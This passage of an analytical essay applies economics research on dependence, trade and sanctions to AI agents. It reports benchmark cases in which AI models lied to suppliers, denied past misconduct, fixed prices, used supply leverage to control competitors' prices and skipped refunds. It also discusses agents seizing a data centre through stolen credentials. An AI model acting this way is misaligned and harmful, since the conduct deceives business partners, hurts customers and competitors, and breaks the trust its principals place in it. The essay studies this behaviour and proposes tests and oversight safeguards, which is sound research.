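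Another tactic had more to do with dependence. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and months later denied having done so. Such referrals worsen a competitor's exit option. A competitor that believes the best wholesale price for a drink is $1.80, when it is really $1.35, will see an offer of $1.70 as a bargain.

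### Using supply to control a competitor's prices

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview as models that used "supply leverage to dictate a competitor's prices". An online digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, titled *Andon Labs*, describes an early version of the model that turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. The digest classes this as supply chain coercion and calls it an outlier, but also describes that version as much more aggressive than Opus 4.6.

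Claude Fable 5 planned something similar in June. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model writes of making a profit while locking a competitor "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and it intended to dictate the competitor's prices. This is the clearest statement of intent in these tests, but it is only a plan, and Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

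In July, according to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Such an offer can start as an inducement and later become a threat. In an invented example, a competitor buys drinks from a wholesaler at 1.35 dollars and sells 100 a week at 2.25, making 90 dollars. Opus 5 offers to supply the drinks at 1.10 if the competitor charges 2.50. At that price the competitor sells only 70 a week but makes 98 dollars, so it accepts, and some of its former customers move to Opus 5's machine.

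Nobody has coerced anyone so far. The competitor then stops dealing with its wholesaler, which goes out of business. Finding another wholesaler would now take two weeks, during which the competitor would lose 196 dollars in profit. Opus 5 can use that loss to demand a retail price of 2.75, which the competitor would have refused at the start. The influence effect Hirschman described also often began with a generous price. The first offer alone would look like an ordinary discount, so a test for this behaviour has to run long enough for the competitor's alternatives to disappear.

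### Results from other models

Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved quite differently from the Claude models before it. Andon Labs found no case of it using supply leverage or deceiving anyone. It still joined price-fixing agreements, though less often than its predecessors.

Opus 4.8 also threatened competitors that broke such agreements. In one message it warned that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that a third competitor would run out of money first in a price war. This threat works much like exploiting dependence, because the party that can endure the losses longer has the advantage, but it does not rely on the competitor needing anything from Opus 4.8. If a price war cost each side 20 dollars a day, a competitor with 1,000 dollars would last 50 days, while one with 4,000 would last 200.

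GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices in the five Arena games that included Fable 5. It had already beaten Opus 4.7 in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in this comparison, but Andon Labs also cites GPT-5.5 as a model that scored well without misconduct.

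Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the September tests. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol did not collude either, but it was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Price-fixing with competitors | Lies to suppliers |
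|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organised it | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | April to June | Refused | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May and June | Joined | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Started it | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | In all six games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Refused | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | September | None | Yes |

A model's record on one of the two kinds of misconduct is a poor guide to its record on the other. Neither is the same as exploiting dependence. Competitors can take money from customers by fixing prices even if none of them depends on the others. Much of the press coverage was about price-fixing, which can make it seem there is more evidence on dependence than there is.

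Changes between releases also make it risky to generalise about "AI agents". Supply leverage appeared in three Claude models, was absent from Opus 4.8 and returned as a plan in Fable 5 within two weeks. Greater capability does not explain this pattern. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in the solo game, about $15,500, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Training probably matters more, although Andon Labs' results cannot show which part of it made the difference.

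### Whether exploitation paid

The models that colluded or tried to control competitors did not usually win. In the July game with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about 7,400 dollars, Opus 5 with 7,000 and Kimi K3 with 3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5's record 11,182 dollars was its average when it played alone, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes it to "competitive vending machine operation". In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and none of the three models colluded.

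This result is easy to explain for price-fixing, because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. A model that stays out of an agreement can slightly undercut the agreed price and take most of the sales. Supply leverage has a similar weakness, since any other competitor can offer to supply the dependent one. Both tactics would probably be more profitable if there were fewer alternatives. The three vending-machine operators can all email the same wholesalers, so they are a poor model of agents that must share one power grid.

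### Exit options and patience in bargaining

Several models that never controlled a competitor's supply lied about their own alternatives. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying 1.35 dollars for each soda and asked its supplier for a price of 1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it was already paying 1.00, and that supplier matched the price, which cut the model's cost by 26 per cent. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

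Opus 5.5 therefore acted as if a better exit option brings a better price. By contrast, language models in experiments from December 2025 largely ignored the strength of their own exit options when they bargained. Those models were older, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that inventing a rival quote is a familiar sales tactic that a model could copy from its training text, while working out the value of a real alternative takes a calculation.

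Ignoring an exit option is not always a mistake, however. In the example for Wagner's argument, the energy agent could make 40 elsewhere and got 70 of the 100, because the two agents split only what the deal added. Under another rule, equally patient parties split the whole 100 evenly, because neither would leave a deal worth 50 to get 40. The exit option then matters only if it is worth more than 50. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested both rules on people in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), and the second fitted their behavior better. A model that accepts 50 may therefore be bargaining sensibly if it could get 40 elsewhere, but it loses 10 if it could get 60.

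An agent also has to respond to another party's need in order to exploit it, and in an early experiment GPT-4 responded with generosity. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi and colleagues had one model pretend to be desperate when it bargained with GPT-4, which raised the pretending model's payoff by about 20 per cent. Two years later, Opus 4.6 instead charged a needy partner more. The settings differ too much to show a trend, because only Opus 4.6 was running a business for a simulated year, but the results do show that models can respond to a needy partner in either way.

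Patience affects bargaining as well. In the standard model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns to make offers, and delay makes the deal worth less to each of them. If A moves first, and the parties value a deal one round later at $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ times its present value, A's share is

$$\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}$$

If $\delta_A$ is 0.95 and $\delta_B$ is 0.90, A gets 69 per cent. If the values are reversed, A gets only 34 per cent, although it still moves first.

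In 9,840 supply-chain negotiations with language models, reported in August 2026, the patience that the prompt assigned to each agent explained most of how the gains were divided. More patient agents tended to get more, which is the direction Rubinstein's theory predicts, but the main source of leverage was chosen by whoever wrote the prompt. A firm that tells its purchasing agent to close a deal today may give up money even if it has plenty of stock and five other suppliers.

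A fixed instruction can also hide real dependence. A shop's agent should become less patient as its shelves empty, because the shop loses more sales with each day of delay. If the prompt tells the agent to stay calm, it may hold out for a better price until the shop has nothing left to sell. A supplier trying to exploit the shop's need would then meet resistance that makes little economic sense. Experiments that tell agents how patient to be cannot show whether agents can work out from a partner's circumstances how badly it needs a deal.

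Agents in a March 2026 market study failed to act strategically, which is another reason for caution. An agent that leaves a dependent partner alone may be acting fairly, or it may have failed to notice that it could exploit the partner. For example, Opus 4.8's better conduct towards competitors might partly reflect poor business skills, since it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence of restraint because it won while refusing to collude.

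### Whether agents choose the same partners

An agent can be a hub only if many others choose to deal with it. Some experiments suggest that language models would concentrate their choices on a few options, though the experiments concern social ties and shopping more than compute or energy.

In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023), De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia let agents running on GPT-3.5 choose whom to follow in a simulated social network. A few agents ended up with far more followers than the rest, partly because the model favoured some names over others. This bias could produce extremely centralised networks, but it disappeared when the researchers renamed the agents. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), Papachristou and Yuan also found that several models were more likely to connect to agents that already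 had many ties.

Microsoft researchers found a different bias in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding fast helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering a better product. A business with the quickest connection could win most customers without being the best or the cheapest. Since many agents run on the same few models, they may all share such a bias.

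These results are only a first step towards a hub with leverage. Following another agent takes no effort, and one agent can follow hundreds, so a popular agent can lose followers quickly. Customers would also move to smaller suppliers once the largest reached capacity, which cannot happen in a network of followers.

A simple test would measure how strongly agents favour popular suppliers. Suppose each agent chooses a supplier with probability proportional to $k^\gamma$, where $k$ is the supplier's number of customers. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the largest supplier's lead tends to grow, as with the three cloud hosts in the earlier example. An experimenter could offer an agent two suppliers with the same price and quality, one with 60 customers and the other with 30. An agent that chose the larger one two times in three would have a $\gamma$ of 1, and one that chose it four times in five would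 have a $\gamma$ of 2. Varying the suppliers' names and the order of their offers would separate the effect of popularity from the biases that De Marzo and the Microsoft researchers found.

### Limits of the evidence

Vending-Bench's instructions push models towards hard bargaining. The prompt tells each model to maximise profit and says that only its final balance counts. For Mythos Preview, the Arena prompt added that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others would be shut down.

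Such a prompt makes a competitor's loss nearly as valuable to an agent as its own gain. Suppose an agent has 5,000 dollars and its competitor has 5,100, and cutting off supplies would cost the agent 100 and the competitor 400. An agent that cared only about money would keep supplying, but one that had to finish first would cut off supplies to take the lead, 4,900 to 4,700. Enemies in Drezner's account reason the same way when they care about relative losses. Most commercial agents would have less reason to weaken a trading partner, although firms give their agents profit targets and sometimes want to drive a competitor out.

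The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customers were simulated "anyway", so this awareness may have made it behave worse than it would with real people. But Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude in case the simulation punished collusion. More realistic scenarios might therefore reveal either more exploitation or less.

Andon Labs contrasts Opus 4.8's reasons with those of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected collusion as unethical. A model that refrains because a competitor might report it could behave differently if it held a hub and its competitors could not risk complaining. Fable 5 was willing to fix prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much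 harm it would do.

The number of games is also small. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing agreements in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same tendency, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The contrast between Opus 5 (six games out of six) and Opus 5.5 (none out of four) is better supported, because chance alone would put all six on Opus 5's side only once in 210 times. But these two models faced different opponents, and an agent has more opportunities to join an agreement if its opponents keep proposing one.

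Small numbers of games are a greater problem for studying rare behaviour such as supply leverage. If a model used it in one game in ten, an experimenter who ran four games would miss it about two times in three, and would need 29 games for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Finally, little is at stake in the game. The business belongs to a fictional company, and bankruptcy only ends a model's run. The Arena is therefore a better guide to how an agent might treat a client's competitors than to how future agents without principals would behave.

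### A test that varies only dependence

The Arena shows that some models take advantage of a competitor's need, but not how much the need itself affects their behavior. To find out, an experimenter could save a game at the moment a competitor runs out of stock, then replay it with the competitor's wholesaler delivering either the next day or in 30 days. Both versions would have the same history, prices and emails, so any consistent difference in what the model demands would come from the competitor's dependence.

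The model would need to see the delivery time, perhaps in a message from the wholesaler. The experimenter would record the price the model charges and any conditions it attaches, such as a minimum retail price or a promise not to buy elsewhere. After each trial, a separate copy of the model would estimate how much the competitor would lose without a deal. If the model demanded no more in the 30-day version even though the copy could estimate the loss, the model would have shown restraint. The result would be weak evidence about the model's willingness to exploit anyone if the copy could not estimate the loss.

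Half the trials would tell the model to maximise profit, as is usual, and half would tell it to run the business in a way its owner could defend in public. If demands rose with the delivery time only under the profit instruction, a principal could prevent most exploitation with a better prompt. If they rose under both, the principal would need limits that did not depend on the model following instructions, such as requiring a person to approve any new condition on supply.

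If dependence raised the share of trials with such a condition from 10 to 30 per cent, the experimenter would need about 62 trials of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase under one instruction. Running full years would be expensive. Andon Labs puts the cost of one solo year at 104 dollars for GPT-6 Sol, 476 for Opus 5.5 and 810 for GPT-6 Astra, so 124 trials covering both versions would cost about 59,000 dollars with Opus 5.5. Replaying only the few weeks after the competitor runs out would cost far less. It would also leave money for trials with real goods and small real losses, in which a model could not excuse its demands by pointing out that the customers were simulated.

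## Whether coerced parties comply, find substitutes or fight

Suppose an agent runs a data centre and its power supplier threatens to cut it off, which would cost it 10 a month. The supplier wants a concession worth 40. The agent can comply, refuse and wait for another supply, or try to seize the power plant. Trying to seize it costs 20. Success restores the power at once, but after a failure the agent has to wait for the other supply anyway. Its cheapest choice depends on how long that wait is and how likely the attempt is to succeed:

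| Wait for another supply | Chance of seizing the plant | Cost of complying | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of seizing | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 40 | 60 | 50 | Comply |
| 3 months | 50% | 40 | 30 | 35 | Wait |
| 6 months | 80% | 40 | 60 | 32 | Seize |

Only states have a long record of choosing whether to comply, find substitutes or fight when coerced. Some researchers have used that record to study whether countries that trade with each other fight less, and others whether threatened countries give in.

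### Trade and war

Oneal and Russett (1997), in *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, studied pairs of countries with a realistic chance of fighting (neighbours and pairs that included a major power) from 1950 to 1985. They measured the trade between two countries as a share of each one's GDP and used the lower figure, because the less dependent country has less to restrain it. Pairs that traded more had fewer military disputes, and so did countries that traded more with the world overall.

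Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Low to moderate interdependence made disputes less likely, but extensive interdependence made them more likely. Her data cover 14,341 dyad years (one pair of countries in one year), with 270 disputes and 14 wars, and she controlled for shared borders, democracy, alliances and relative strength. She found no effect of trade on wars, but with only 14 wars in the data, she could easily have missed an effect.

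Barbieri also measured how even the dependence was. If $s_A$ is the share of A's total trade that it does with B, and $s_B$ is the equivalent for B, then

$$\text{salience} = \sqrt{s_A s_B}, \qquad \text{symmetry} = 1 - |s_A - s_B|$$

and interdependence is the product of the two. Shares of 60 and 1.5 per cent, roughly those of Bulgaria and Germany in 1938, give a symmetry of 0.42 and an interdependence of 0.04. Two countries that each do 20 per cent of their trade with the other have a symmetry of 1 and an interdependence of 0.20. Barbieri found that trade was most likely to bring peace between mutually dependent partners, as Hirschman's argument would suggest. But extreme interdependence carried the greatest risk of conflict whether it was even or lopsided.

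A high score on her measure of symmetry can mean either balanced dependence or almost no dependence. Two countries that hardly trade also score close to 1, because the difference between two tiny shares is tiny.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they measure trade. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, point out that the two measures differ only by a country's openness to trade:

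$$\frac{\text{trade with partner}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{\text{trade with partner}}{\text{total trade}} \times \frac{\text{total trade}}{\text{GDP}}$$

Barbieri measures a country's trade tie with a partner as a share of its total trade, while Oneal and Russett measure it as a share of GDP. The two measures can rank the same ties in opposite order. For example, a country with a GDP of 1,000 and total trade of 100 that does half its trade with one partner has a tie of 50 per cent by Barbieri's measure and 5 per cent by Oneal and Russett's. A country with the same GDP and total trade of 800 that does a fifth of its trade with one partner has a tie of 20 per cent by the first measure and 16 per cent by the second. When Gartzke and Li tested both measures, a higher share of total trade went with more disputes and a higher share of GDP went with fewer. A country that does a large share of its trade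 with one partner often has a fairly closed economy, and would lose little if the trade stopped. The GDP measure is therefore the better guide to restraint, though neither measure includes how easily a country could replace its partner.

The result also depends on which pairs of countries a study includes. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, a later defence of the liberal result, found no link between trade and peace across all pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992, but found one among neighbours and pairs that included a major power. Most other pairs have little to fight about whether or not they trade. Barbieri's study also left out the distance between countries, and nearby countries tend both to trade more and to fight more.

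### Trade with everyone else

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, separate a country's trade with a possible enemy from its trade with everyone else. In their model, two governments negotiate over a dispute, but each knows more than the other about how it would fare in a war, so talks can fail. The chance that the dispute escalates is

$$\Pr = 1 - \frac{1}{4V^2}\cdot\frac{L^2}{W_i W_j}$$

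Here $L$ is the two countries' combined loss from fighting, $W_i$ and $W_j$ are how well off each expects to be in a war, and $V$ measures how much each side knows that the other does not. Suppose $V$ is 0.5 and each country has 100 in peacetime. If war would leave each with 80, the chance of escalation is 75 per cent. If both trade enough with other countries that war would leave each with 85, the chance rises to 88 per cent. Trade with third countries gives each side an alternative, so it loses less by fighting any one partner.

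They tested this on 223,788 observations of pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000, of which 1,223 involved a military conflict. A conflict cut trade between the two countries by more than a third and the trade took about 17 years to recover, but their trade with other countries hardly changed. Martin and colleagues then estimated how likely countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart would have been to fight in 2000 if their trade had stayed at its 1970 level:

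| Trade with each other | Trade with other countries | Yearly chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

Thirty years of growth in trade between neighbouring countries lowered the risk of conflict between them, but growth in their trade with other countries raised it by about three times as much. Overall, the risk rose by about a fifth. The effects were very small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

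The evidence that trade restrains conflict is weaker than the evidence that it adds risk. When Martin and colleagues compare each pair of countries with itself over time, the benefit of trading with each other disappears, while the risk from trading with others remains. They attribute this to poor trade data for countries in conflict, and report that other estimation methods support both effects. Their result also conflicts with Oneal and Russett's finding that total trade makes countries more peaceful. This may be partly because Martin and colleagues exclude trade within the pair from the total and let its effect vary with distance.

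If agents are less likely to attack suppliers they depend on, diversification carries a risk that Hirschman's advice to small countries leaves out. An agent with five suppliers of compute is hard to coerce, but it also has little to lose by attacking one of them.

### How often sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known record of whether economic pressure makes governments give in. They score each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success. In their 1990 edition, sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 cases since 1914, about 35 per cent. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) has many more cases but a similar success rate. Sanctions worked about half the time when the sender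 wanted a modest change of policy, and less often when it wanted something larger.

In *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, her slides about the third edition, Elliott warns that the data are qualitative and the cases differ greatly. Twelve economic and political variables explain less than a quarter of the variation in outcomes.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back over the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted only five:

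| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force settled the dispute, directly or indirectly | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

This lowers the success rate to about 4 per cent. Counting the 18 cases that involved force as successes would raise it to 20 per cent, so much of the disagreement is about how to treat sanctions combined with force. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions work on their own, but those 18 cases are relevant to anyone who wants to know what a hub adds to the power of a party that can also attack.

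Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to bear a lot of hardship before they give in to foreigners. Capable governments also find substitutes, and unpopular rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents.

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that a government actually imposed. A target that expects to give in eventually does better to give in before the sanctions start, so the easiest successes may never enter the record. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for them in 195 disputes where American law made officials announce their threats. The figures show how often the target made significant concessions:

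| Subject of the dispute | Threat only | Sanctions imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Counting only the sanctions that the United States imposed gives it a success rate of 42 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for all 195 disputes. Drezner found a similar gap for Russia in the 1990s. One database listed five cases of Russian sanctions, of which 40 per cent succeeded. His own list, which included threats, had 39 cases, of which 59 per cent succeeded.

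The American disputes were about matters such as fishing methods and patents, and Pape excludes trade disputes because governments give way more easily when only money is at stake. Drezner replies that higher stakes would lower the success rate of both threats and sanctions, so threats would still succeed more often. That is a good answer to the claim that sanctions never work, but it doesn't show how often threats succeed in security disputes. The two studies are compatible if targets often concede quickly on small matters but seldom concede on large ones.

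### Russian gas in 2022

Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. At the end of March 2022, a month after invading Ukraine, it demanded that European buyers pay in roubles through a Russian bank. Several of the largest buyers, including Germany's Uniper and Italy's Eni, opened accounts at the bank. Companies in Poland, Bulgaria and Finland refused, and Russia cut them off. Poland could refuse because its contract was due to end that year, it already had a terminal for liquefied gas, and a pipeline from Norway was due to open in the autumn.

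Russia then reduced the flow through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, and stopped it at the start of September. It blamed technical faults at first, but the Kremlin then said that full supplies would not return until Western countries lifted their sanctions, which they did not do. Later that month explosions wrecked most of the Nord Stream lines, which left Russia with less to offer in return for a concession.

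The International Energy Agency estimates that Russia sent about 80 billion cubic metres less gas to the EU by pipeline in 2022 than in 2021. Europe made up most of the difference by importing more liquefied gas and cutting its gas use by 13 per cent. Germany opened its first floating import terminal in December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. By 2023, Russia supplied about 15 per cent of the EU's pipeline and liquefied gas imports combined.

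Europe paid heavily for gas in the meantime. The benchmark price passed 300 euros per megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than ten times its level in early 2021. European buyers outbid poorer countries for cargoes, and Pakistan had blackouts partly because it lacked gas. Russia lost most of its best market, and its state gas company, Gazprom, reported a loss for 2023, its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

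The case fits the statistics on sanctions well. Large buyers accepted a small demand about how to pay, while governments refused a large one about the war. But Russia may have wanted to weaken Europe whether or not Europe complied, in which case coercion had little chance of succeeding.

### Rare earths in 2025

In early April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on China. Within days China imposed tariffs of its own and began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and magnets containing them. The American tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent the following week. In May the two governments agreed to a truce that lowered the American tariff to 30 per cent and China's from 125 to 10 per cent.

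Michael Froman, a former US trade representative, attributes part of this retreat to rare earths, about 90 per cent of which are processed in China. In *America is risking its biggest asset*, he argues that the threat of cutting off that supply helped push the United States towards a more moderate trade policy. This is plausible, but American shops were also running short of Chinese goods and investors had been selling US government bonds, so the tariff might have fallen anyway.

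The dispute that autumn is better evidence. China announced wider controls in October, and the United States threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. At the end of the month, the two governments suspended both measures for a year. The United States also halved one of its existing tariffs and suspended a new rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. China therefore gained more than a return to the previous position.

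Substitutes came slowly. Froman cites more than 40 billion dollars in American critical-minerals deals since January 2025 and progress on magnets that do not need rare earths, but the main new magnet factory backed by the US government was not due to start up until 2028. After China restricted Japan's supplies in 2010, Japan needed more than ten years to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60.

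The United States began this dispute as the coercer, using tariffs to seek concessions from China. China fought back without force by making a threat of its own, rather than complying or finding a substitute. A party that holds a chokepoint in one network can respond this way to coercion in another, though most targets in the sanctions record could not.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

During the 2026 war, Iran used its ability to close the Strait of Hormuz or charge tolls on the ships it let through. Froman writes that Iran, although much weaker militarily, shifted the focus of its talks with the United States from its nuclear programme and missiles to reopening the strait. This was a real bargaining gain, but Froman describes no concession on the nuclear programme or missiles, and Iran was offering to restore the access that ships had before the war.

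Oil exporters responded by sending more crude through pipelines and other ports. The share of the region's crude that avoided the strait rose from 17 to about 40 per cent within a year, according to figures from the data company Kpler cited by Froman. He concludes that Iran's leverage may already be weakening.

But the change in share may exaggerate how much oil the exporters rerouted. Suppose the region exported 100 barrels before the war, 17 of them by other routes. If the closure cut total exports to 42.5 barrels and the other routes still carried 17, their share would rise to 40 per cent even though they carried no more oil. If total exports stayed at 100, the other routes would be carrying 23 barrels more. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were expanding their pipelines, so the actual increase was probably between these two cases. Froman also notes that Iran can attack pipelines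 and ports, and that other goods still need the strait.

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates already had pipelines that avoided the strait, so they could divert oil quickly. Europe had to build some of its import terminals, while buyers of rare earths needed new mines, refineries and factories. The dollar's leverage has declined even more slowly. Froman reports that the dollar's share of central banks' reserves fell from over 70 per cent in 2000 to 57 per cent, about half a percentage point a year.

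### The economic security dilemma

Governments have responded to these episodes by reducing their own dependence and acquiring chokepoints they could use in return. In an October 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan argue that this creates an economic security dilemma. The term adapts an idea about weapons that the political scientist Robert Jervis developed. A country that arms itself for defence can frighten its neighbour into arming too, leaving both less safe. In the economic version, when one side protects itself against coercion, the other sees it as preparing to coerce.

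China's controls on rare earths are an example. Chinese leaders believed that the United States could use global networks to threaten their vital interests and that they had no way to respond. They then built a licensing system that closely resembles the American one. *China's economic security growth model and implications for the US-China security dilemma* (Tan, 2026) describes these legal tools as part of a wider policy that includes technological self-reliance. The United States could see the system as a weapon, and China used it as one in 2025. Further American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China could lead it to restrict rare earths again.

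Even a defensive step can cause alarm. In the earlier example of a data centre and a power plant, the power-plant agent did not seize the data centre because it expected to gain 32 but lose 25 in future trade and 15 in the attempt. If it finds a second customer as insurance, it would lose only 10 in future trade. Its total loss would then be 25, less than the gain of 32, so an attack would be worthwhile. The power-plant agent may not intend to attack, but the data-centre agent cannot be sure. The data-centre agent also has a reason to make its own demands now, before its leverage disappears.

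*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) estimates this trade-off for the United States and China. In its model, the two countries are more likely to settle a dispute when their total losses from a war would be larger, and the difference between their losses determines which of them has to make concessions. The total corresponds to Emerson's cohesion, and the difference to his power advantage. The paper estimates that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace. These concessions shrank as the United States came to rely more on Chinese goods, and by 2015 they had disappeared.

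An American tariff reduces that reliance and improves the American bargaining position, but it also makes war more likely. The model's best tariff on Chinese goods is 13 per cent if war is ignored and 8 per cent if it is taken into account. The best tariff returns to 13 per cent only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls below 60 per cent, because limiting the damage from a war then matters more than preventing one. China's concessions are calculated from trade data rather than observed, and the exact tariffs depend on how likely Mayer and colleagues assume war to be.

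The dilemma is probably less severe when governments build substitutes than when they build new chokepoints. Europe's gas terminals cost Russia money but gave Europe no new way to cut anyone off, whereas an export-licensing system can protect its owner only by threatening others. Governments that want safety without frightening their rivals should therefore prefer stockpiles and second suppliers, although these still weaken restraint.

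### What would change for AI agents

Agents could replace software much faster than states replace pipelines, which would shorten the wait in the opening example and make refusing easier. Physical substitutes would still take years. The cases of gas and oil suggest that spare capacity matters more than how quickly the target reacts. If data centres are full, a rich agent can find a substitute only by outbidding somebody else, as European gas buyers did. The original supplier would lose its leverage over that agent, but poorer agents would be short of compute.

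An agent without a principal would have no public to rally, so Pape's main explanation for defiance would not apply to it. Such an agent might concede more readily than a country whenever conceding would do it less harm than resisting. But it would also lack the citizens and exporters who sometimes press a government to give in. Developers could also train an agent to refuse all threats so that nobody gains by threatening it, and that agent might hold out long after a government would have settled. Agents in use in 2026 do have principals, and a firm that learned of a threat could still refuse out of pride or concern for its reputation.

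Disputes between agents could also escalate too quickly for anyone to reconsider. The United States and China took about a week to raise their tariffs above 100 per cent and another month to agree to lower them. Each round gave officials time to see the damage and call the other side. Two agents that answered every restriction with a larger one could escalate as far in seconds and cut off both principals before either noticed. Speed might also help them settle, if they could exchange offers just as fast. In some of the environmental disputes that Drezner studied, the target gave in within days of the sanctions starting, once it saw that the United States was not bluffing. An agent could see this and concede within seconds. A required delay before any cutoff would keep most of that benefit and give principals time to intervene.

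Seizing the hub may be a more realistic option for agents than for most states. A country that depends on foreign gas can rarely capture the gas fields, but an agent might take over a data centre by stealing an administrator's credentials, with no army and little warning. In the opening example, raising the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent was enough to make force a better option than complying. Good computer security would therefore protect the hub holder's property and make coerced agents more likely to comply or look for substitutes than to fight. The threat of prosecution gives agents with principals another reason not to attack. A future agent without a principal would have less to fear from the law, unless a state could find it and switch it off.

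Researchers would learn most from a real dispute in which one agent threatens to cut off another whose reserves will run out before a substitute arrives. They would need a full record of threats, including those never carried out, and would have to keep observing both agents after the substitute was ready. If the target complied and stood by its concession even then, dependence would have given the first agent lasting power. If it complied but later withdrew the concession, or held out until the substitute arrived, the evidence would favor the view that leverage wears out. An attempt to seize the hub would count against both views, and against the hope that dependence restrains conflict.

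## Whether a hub holder can bind itself

Customers can safely depend on a hub if its holder promises not to exploit them and they have good reason to believe the promise. But the holder makes the promise while customers still have alternatives, and has to keep it after they have let those alternatives decay. By then, the holder has much more to gain by breaking it. Economists call this a commitment problem. The holder may gain from restraint because fewer customers then prepare to leave, but only if customers expect the restraint to last.

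### When future business is worth more than a squeeze

In the earlier payment example, the holder of the global system could promise to charge a customer only 20, then demand 60 once the customer's own system had decayed. Suppose the holder looks two years ahead. If it keeps its promise, it collects 20 this year and, because traffic is growing, 50 next year. If it demands 60 this year, it collects nothing next year, because the customer leaves. Keeping the promise brings in 70 in total, so the holder keeps it. But if there is only a 70 per cent chance that the customer will still need the hub next year, keeping the promise brings in an expected 20 + 35 = 55, and the holder does better to demand 60 now.

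The temptation is greater if the customer needs a long time to leave, because the squeeze then lasts longer. Suppose the holder can charge an honest fee of $h$ a month or a squeezed fee of $s$, the customer needs $n$ months to leave, and $\delta$ is the chance each month that the business lasts into the next. The holder keeps its promise if

$$\frac{h}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{s\,(1-\delta^n)}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta^n \ge 1-\frac{h}{s}$$

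With monthly fees of 20 and 60, this gives:

| Time the customer needs to leave | Lowest $\delta$ at which the promise holds | How long the holder must expect the business to last |
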